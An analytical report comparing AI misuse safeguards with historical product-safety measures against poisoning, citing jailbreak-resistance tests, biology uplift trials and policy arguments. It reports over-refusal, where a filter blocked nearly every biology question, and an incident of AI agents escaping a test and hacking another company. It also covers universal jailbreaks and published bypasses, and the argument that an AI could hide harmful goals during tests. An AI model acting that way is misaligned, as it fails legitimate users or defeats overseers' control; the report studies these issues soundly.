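This is real progress, but part of the gap exists because the 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour attack required finding a new one. If somebody published the new weakness, the next attacker might need only minutes.

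The institute has found a universal jailbreak, meaning a bypass that works for many kinds of harmful request, for every system it has tested. Basic attacks worked on some recent models, and protection was often weaker for subjects other than biology. More capable models were not reliably safer, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute thinks resistance depends mainly on how much work the developer puts into its defences.

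We can also measure a safeguard's strength by the cost of defeating it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that this cost varies more than a hundredfold among four leading models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak for less than an estimated $14,000. This result is impressive, but Clymer and colleagues' novice could have twice that much to spend.

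All these figures depend on what counts as a bypass. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have defeated Fable 5's safeguards soon after its launch, and Anthropic replied that the hacker's result was not a real jailbreak. The AI Security Institute counts a bypass only if the model's answers are then nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

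The institute may struggle to continue these comparisons. It has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes reports that two of the most important developers would not give the institute their new models.

### Novices in a real laboratory

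A safeguard can prevent only the harm that the AI would otherwise add. By early 2025, that potential harm looked large in biology because OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks related to building a virus from its genetic sequence, including measuring liquids, growing cells and joining pieces of DNA.

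| Result | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The first compares four people with five, so it is weak evidence for or against an effect. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and at the actual completion rate the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure, even if they didn't finish it.

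This may be partly because beginners could not tell good advice from bad. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

AI helped much more with work on paper or a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The study was small and only partly randomised, but the effect was large. The AI Security Institute found that AI multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure by 4.7. But *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit. In that study, led by Amazon, people with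 minimal scientific training wrote attack plans for four types of weapon, and AI gave a clear advantage over internet search only for radiological weapons.

As with bitter antifreeze, a large effect in an easy test can shrink in conditions closer to real life.

### The most that refusals could prevent

If AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed, perfect refusals would prevent 0.4 of every 1.4 successes, or about 29%. At the top of Hong and colleagues' range they would prevent 62%, and at the bottom they would prevent none. So on the 2025 evidence, most novices who could succeed with AI might well succeed without it, though there would still be very few of them.

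The share could be higher now because today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025. Nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial of these newer models. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. The AI Security Institute found in its own unpublished studies that novices who used AI more during an experiment were more likely to succeed, but Hong and colleagues found no such link.

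The trial also gives reason for caution about expert judgement, which supplies most of the uplift model's inputs. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 47 biosecurity and virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The forecast was that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the trial's core tasks. Both figures were much too high, and the predicted gap did not appear.

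### What testers' hours leave out

Paid testers are usually more skilled than a novice attacker, so their times may overstate the danger from any one novice. But there may be many attackers, and only one has to succeed if that person shares the method. If 1,000 people each have a 0.5% chance of finding a bypass in a given month, the chance that at least one does is more than 99%. In the earlier example, a published bypass that took no time to use would raise the added damage from $4 million to $34 million a year until the developer fixed it.

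The uplift model also doesn't account for attackers switching to another AI, because it compares the developer's AI with no AI at all. If attackers could download an equally capable model, they would succeed 4.1 times a year in the example whatever this developer did, but the calculation would still count three of those successes as prevented by its safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

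A fairer baseline is the help attackers can already get. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which novices planned a hypothetical biological attack using either the new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave them material help, but the sample was too small to rule out an important difference.

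The calculation also leaves out harm to legitimate users. A filter that blocks nearly every biology question, as Fable 5's did at launch, will delay testers longer than one that blocks only the dangerous questions, so an assistant that answered nothing would be rated the safest. Clymer and colleagues warn that overcautious tests could burden AI companies, but they do not count the harm to a patient or scientist whose questions are blocked.

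### Incident reports and field trials

The available incident data are mostly individual cases, such as the suspected weapons researchers whom Anthropic cut off and the lawsuits over users' deaths. These cases can't show how common misuse is, partly because a company can report only the misuse it detects.

Governments are still working out what companies should have to report. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company, a parliamentary committee asked the British government in September 2026 which reporting rules applied and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The agents acted on their own, but a reporting system could also cover misuse by people.

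Even a complete list of incidents would not show whether safeguards had prevented others. For common kinds of misuse, such as fraud, a proper field evaluation would need at least four things.

- **Harm measured outside the chatbot.** Money lost by victims is a better outcome than the number of requests blocked.
- **A comparison group.** A company could introduce a filter in different countries at different times, in random order, as the Sri Lankan researchers did with training for pesticide sellers. Random assignment by account would work less well, because a blocked user could open another account.
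- **Records from several companies.** Otherwise, a fraudster who moves to a competitor looks like a success.
- **Random samples of both blocked and allowed requests.** Reviewers could then estimate how many harmless users the filter stops and how many harmful requests it misses.

Leaving some countries without protection against the most dangerous requests would be hard to justify, but companies could still learn from changes they plan to make anyway. When a company narrows a filter that blocks too much, as Anthropic did for biology, it could start with randomly chosen customers and compare them with the rest.

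Counting attacks before and after a safeguard is introduced would not work for attacks as rare as the Tylenol murders. If a type of attack happened twice a year on average, about one year in seven would have none by chance, and it would take roughly a decade to confirm that a safeguard had halved the rate. Developers will therefore have to keep relying on models like Clymer and colleagues' for the worst harms. They could at least test these models on fraud, by predicting how much a new filter will reduce losses and then checking the prediction.

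## What separates the measures that worked from those that failed

Outcome studies of medicine caps, laundry packets and pesticide bans estimate what would have happened without those measures. No comparable studies exist yet for the AI safeguards, so the last three rows of the table rely on tests and individual cases.

| Measure | Whom it should stop | Where it acts | Best outcome evidence | Whom it missed | Substitution |
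|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-resistant caps | Children under five | Opening the package | Prescription-drug deaths about 45% lower than expected | Children who found loose or moved pills | Little sign of it in the paraffin trial, which counted every source |
| Bitter antifreeze | Young children | After the first taste | Jobson and colleagues found no fall in ingestions or serious harm | Adults intending self-harm | Not measured |
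| Laundry packet standard | Children under six | Container, film and taste | Rodgers linked it to 29% fewer exposures, adjusted for sales | Adults with dementia; children with eye injuries | Not measured |
| Smaller paracetamol packs | People in a suicidal crisis | Purchase | Deaths 43% below trend, though deaths from other drugs also fell | People with a stock at home; people who planned ahead | Some switching, with little effect on deaths |
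| Pesticide locks, seller training and bans | People in a suicidal crisis | Storage, sale and supply | No measurable effect from locks; no results yet for training; bans cut pesticide suicides by 28% to 61% | People with a key; users of products still on sale | Usually small after bans |
| Redesigned OxyContin | People misusing the drug | Snorting and injecting | Misuse down about 40%, but no overall fall in overdose deaths | People who swallowed the tablets; people already dependent | Enough switching to heroin to cancel the benefit |
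| Tamper-evident seals | Poisoners, by alerting buyers | Inspection by the buyer | No usable comparison | Buyers who did not notice | Unknown |
| Chatbot refusals | People in distress and minors | The chatbot's reply | None on injuries or deaths | Users in long conversations | Individual reports of switching chatbots |
| Restricted hacking and biology models | Attackers | Access and the model's reply | None on attacks prevented | Attackers with another capable model | Almost complete for the skills behind the June 2026 order, by Anthropic's tests |
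| Safeguards tested against biological misuse | Novices seeking a weapon | The model's reply | Time to bypass rose from minutes to hours; no outcome data | Anyone who copies a published bypass | Open-weight models are months behind |

### Coverage and stopping rate

Child-resistant caps reduced deaths even though many children found medicine that was not behind a closed cap. In one set of child poisonings described by the CDC, the US public-health agency, someone had not closed the cap properly in 18% of cases and had moved the medicine to another container in 25%. Caps could still help because they stop most children who encounter a closed one.

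Locked pesticide containers seem to have had the opposite problem. The locks probably failed to stop people who had the key. If low coverage had been the main weakness, the containers should have worked better in villages where more households received one. Pearson and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared villages where 86% to 98% of households qualified for a container with villages where only 20% to 77% did. The comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that handing out more containers would not have helped much.

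In experiments, the bitter additive usually stopped further drinking, but it acted too late to matter, since most children seem to stop after a mouthful of antifreeze without it.

### What people used instead

Substitution explains the difference between the pesticide bans and OxyContin better than the strength of either barrier does. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* reports that pesticide suicides in Sri Lanka fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 people between 2011 and 2015, while suicides by all other methods rose from 9.9 to 10.1. Even if the bans caused that whole rise, it offset only about 5% of the fall. Suicides among Sri Lankan men have risen since 2016, so a longer follow-up might give a less favourable figure.

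Other countries had similar results. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* compares suicides by methods other than pesticide poisoning before and after pesticide restrictions in six places. These suicides fell in Germany and South Korea and did not change in the other four.

After the bans, many people in Sri Lanka poisoned themselves with something less likely to kill them, whereas many of those who gave up OxyContin moved to a more dangerous drug. In both cases people kept doing something harmful, so whether the measure saved lives depended on how dangerous the substitute was.

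Offset is the least well measured of the four quantities. Researchers have suggested that caps, seals and abuse-deterrent tablets make people careless, but nobody has observed this directly. In *How an unsolved murder mystery changed our pill bottles* (WTKR, 2018), an expert at Michigan State University said that the Tylenol murders and the packaging that followed made people more conscious of the risks. That would be the opposite effect, but the claim is no better tested.

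### Intent, effort and removing the hazard

The design of a measure must have mattered, because measures in the table that were meant for similar users had different results. Caps and bitter antifreeze were both meant for toddlers, but only the caps helped. Locks and bans were both meant for people in crisis in rural Sri Lanka, but only the bans helped. These results don't fit well with the rival explanation that friction works on people who mean no harm and fails on people who do.

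Intent still matters, mainly through how long it lasts, because somebody dependent on opioids has time to find another supplier.

Baker and Haddon's preference for passive protection explains more of the pattern. Locked storage and seals need continued effort from the people they protect, whereas bans need none. But bitter antifreeze and the new OxyContin tablet were also passive, and neither reduced deaths. Passive protection mostly increases the number of people covered, which helps little if the barrier acts too late or people switch to something worse.

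The evidence only partly supports the remaining explanation, that removing a hazard always works better than putting an obstacle in front of it. The best pesticide bans support it, but bans on the wrong products did not reduce deaths, and removing a hazard can lead people to switch to another method. When countries made household gas less toxic, suicides involving gas fell, but suicides by other methods rose in eight of the 13 countries with usable figures, according to a review that Steeg and colleagues describe. Some of those rises may have had other causes, and the same review found no overall evidence of substitution across gas, pesticide and medicine restrictions.

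OxyContin is also hard to classify here. Purdue withdrew the old tablet completely, so for people who snorted or injected it, the redesign was close to a ban. Removing a hazard is also not always possible. Researchers at Nationwide Children's Hospital would like less toxic laundry packets, but say that developing them will take more research.

The most effective measures worked at the moment of danger without requiring much cooperation, and left people with no equally harmful alternative. Child-resistant caps only partly meet the first condition because they depend on people keeping pills in the container. This is why so many of the remaining poisonings involve pills outside their packaging.

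### What carries over to AI

The poisoning cases give some reason to expect friction to reduce AI misuse. Many people who might misuse a chatbot are probably impulsive or unskilled, and an obstacle can help even if many people get around it, as the limit on paracetamol packs seems to have done. AI companies do not appear to have published how many people give up after a refusal, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

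Four differences make AI misuse harder to stop.

**A jailbreak posted online can make a filter less effective against all users at once**, whereas a toddler who learns to open a cap cannot teach every other toddler. Companies can also update a filter for everyone in days, while old medicine bottles stay in cupboards for years. However, companies cannot update copies of an open-weight model.

**Software can keep retrying.** The packaging test ends after ten minutes, and most children lose interest, but a program can reword a request thousands of times. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a student who used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho in 2019. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them how they had been written. But a company's own servers record repeated attempts, so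 monitoring can catch some of what a filter misses.

**One successful attacker may harm many people.** A cap that stops 80% of children prevents many poisonings, and each failure usually harms only one child. If a single attacker could start an epidemic, stopping 80% of attackers would still leave an intolerable risk. Of the product cases, only the Tylenol murders resemble this, and nobody could measure whether the seals helped.

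**The same AI answer can help both attackers and defenders.** Toddlers have no good reason to open a medicine bottle, so a child-resistant cap can keep out nearly all of them without anyone having to judge a person's purpose. But a question about how to break into a network may come from a criminal or from someone hired to protect it.

### Whether a model can recognise misuse

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, builds its case on this last difference. It argues that a model lacks the context to tell good uses from bad ones. A phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a dangerous link, looks like an ordinary email. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. The model would have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of refusing phishing emails.

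Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, placed where attackers use the model's output. Such defences can work against automated attacks. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by Microsoft and Google researchers that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it.

The at-risk customers that pesticide sellers are known to have missed had all gone to urban shops, which supports the point about context. A chatbot usually knows even less about a new user than an urban shopkeeper knows about a customer.

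Child-resistant caps and pesticide bans weaken the argument, because both reduced deaths without anyone judging the user's intentions. A restriction built into a product can work if honest users lose little by it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, so their position is less absolute than their title suggests. They say that red-teaming and training models to refuse are useful, and that blocking all nude images is a worthwhile trade-off for many developers, even though a model can't determine whether the person shown has consented.

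They also argue that would-be bioterrorists can already find the information online and that the physical work is the hard part. The 2025 laboratory trial gives this some support, though models have improved since.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell look for three conditions that would justify restricting access: the potential harm is large, later defences are not enough, and the restriction can be targeted.

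**case for a restriction = value ratio × targetedness ratio**

- **Value ratio** = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- **Targetedness ratio** = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

Multiplied together, these give the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, so a result above 1 favours the restriction. (The paper's verbal definition turns the targetedness ratio upside down, but its equation treats a higher ratio as better.)

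In the study of pesticide buyers, 28% of those buying for self-harm were drunk, compared with 0.5% of other customers. If a refusal affects both groups equally, turning away drunk customers has a targetedness ratio of 56. Turning them away is then worthwhile if the harm from self-harm purchases is more than 1/56 of the value of all other purchases. The true ratio could be higher, because a farmer can come back sober, or lower, because someone in crisis can try another shop.

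A ban affects every buyer, but the studies found little or no effect on crop yields, so honest users lost little and the ratio could still be high. The pesticide evidence therefore supports the framework if a measure can count as "targeted" because it spares legitimate uses, even when it doesn't single out dangerous people. The evidence also fits the condition about later defences, because Pearson and colleagues doubted that better hospital care could prevent most of these deaths.

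The OxyContin redesign would score well in this calculation if "effect on misuses" meant less snorting and injecting, but close to zero if it meant fewer deaths, including among people who switched to other drugs. Anyone using the formula for AI therefore has to count what users do after they are blocked.

The framework also covers the physical supplies an attacker needs. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), the journal version of the paper, gives the example of screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening could stop an attacker regardless of which model gave the advice, so switching to an open-weight model would not get around it.

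### Friction as the default

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks friction is bad by default, but that destructive acts need more of it than their useful alternatives. He accepts that fully defending against a determined attacker often takes too many resources, so the aim is to make most attacks not worth the effort. When a model might cause a catastrophe, he wants governments to be able to move quickly from making its development inconvenient to prohibiting it.

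His advice to watch relative friction fits the OxyContin case closely, because the redesign made one opioid harder to misuse while heroin remained cheap and easy to buy. The medicine caps also inconvenienced ordinary users, and many people left them off because they were difficult to use. A filter that keeps interrupting legitimate work may likewise lead its users to switch to a model with fewer safeguards.

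In *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?*, Miessler (2026) makes a simpler case for friction between an impulse and a harmful act. He argues that handguns and fentanyl are available all over the world, but grocery stores don't sell them beside the sweets. He wants popular models to decline to help with self-harm or violence and instead ask what is going on. He accepts that unrestricted models will exist, but does not want them to be the norm for billions of people.

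The research on short suicidal crises and the probable benefit of smaller paracetamol packs both support Miessler. This evidence is much less relevant to hacking or planned terrorism, which he puts in the same list, because those attackers may work for months. He also wants open models to be as good as closed ones. Anyone can remove an open model's refusals, so this would protect people who use the default settings but do little about those willing to change them. Somebody who has already downloaded an unrestricted model is in much the same position as a person with a stock of tablets at home.

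### Whether regulators can treat AI like a product

Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, objects to relying on the usual sequence of building a product, testing it and then allowing its sale. He argues that tests cannot reliably show how an advanced AI will behave later, because an AI with harmful goals would have a reason to hide them. In one experiment, simulated organisms evolved to recognise a test environment and behave differently there. He also argues that an AI could do serious damage before its release, for example by escaping from its developer's test computers.

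The product cases support his distrust of tests, since the bitter additive did much better in experiments than in use. But those experiments were misleading because they differed from real life. A bottle cap works the same way whether or not a panel of children is testing it, so nothing in the poisoning research shows how to deal with a product that might behave differently during a test. The OpenAI agents that escaped a test and hacked another company are better evidence for his second concern than anything involving packaging.

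Korzekwa writes about AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, whereas refusals and identity checks are mainly meant to stop people. His argument therefore does little to weaken the case for friction as a defence against misuse. He also accepts that rules like those for products could form part of a wider approach, especially early on. Poison prevention never relied only on approval before sale, since poison centres and hospitals counted injuries afterwards.
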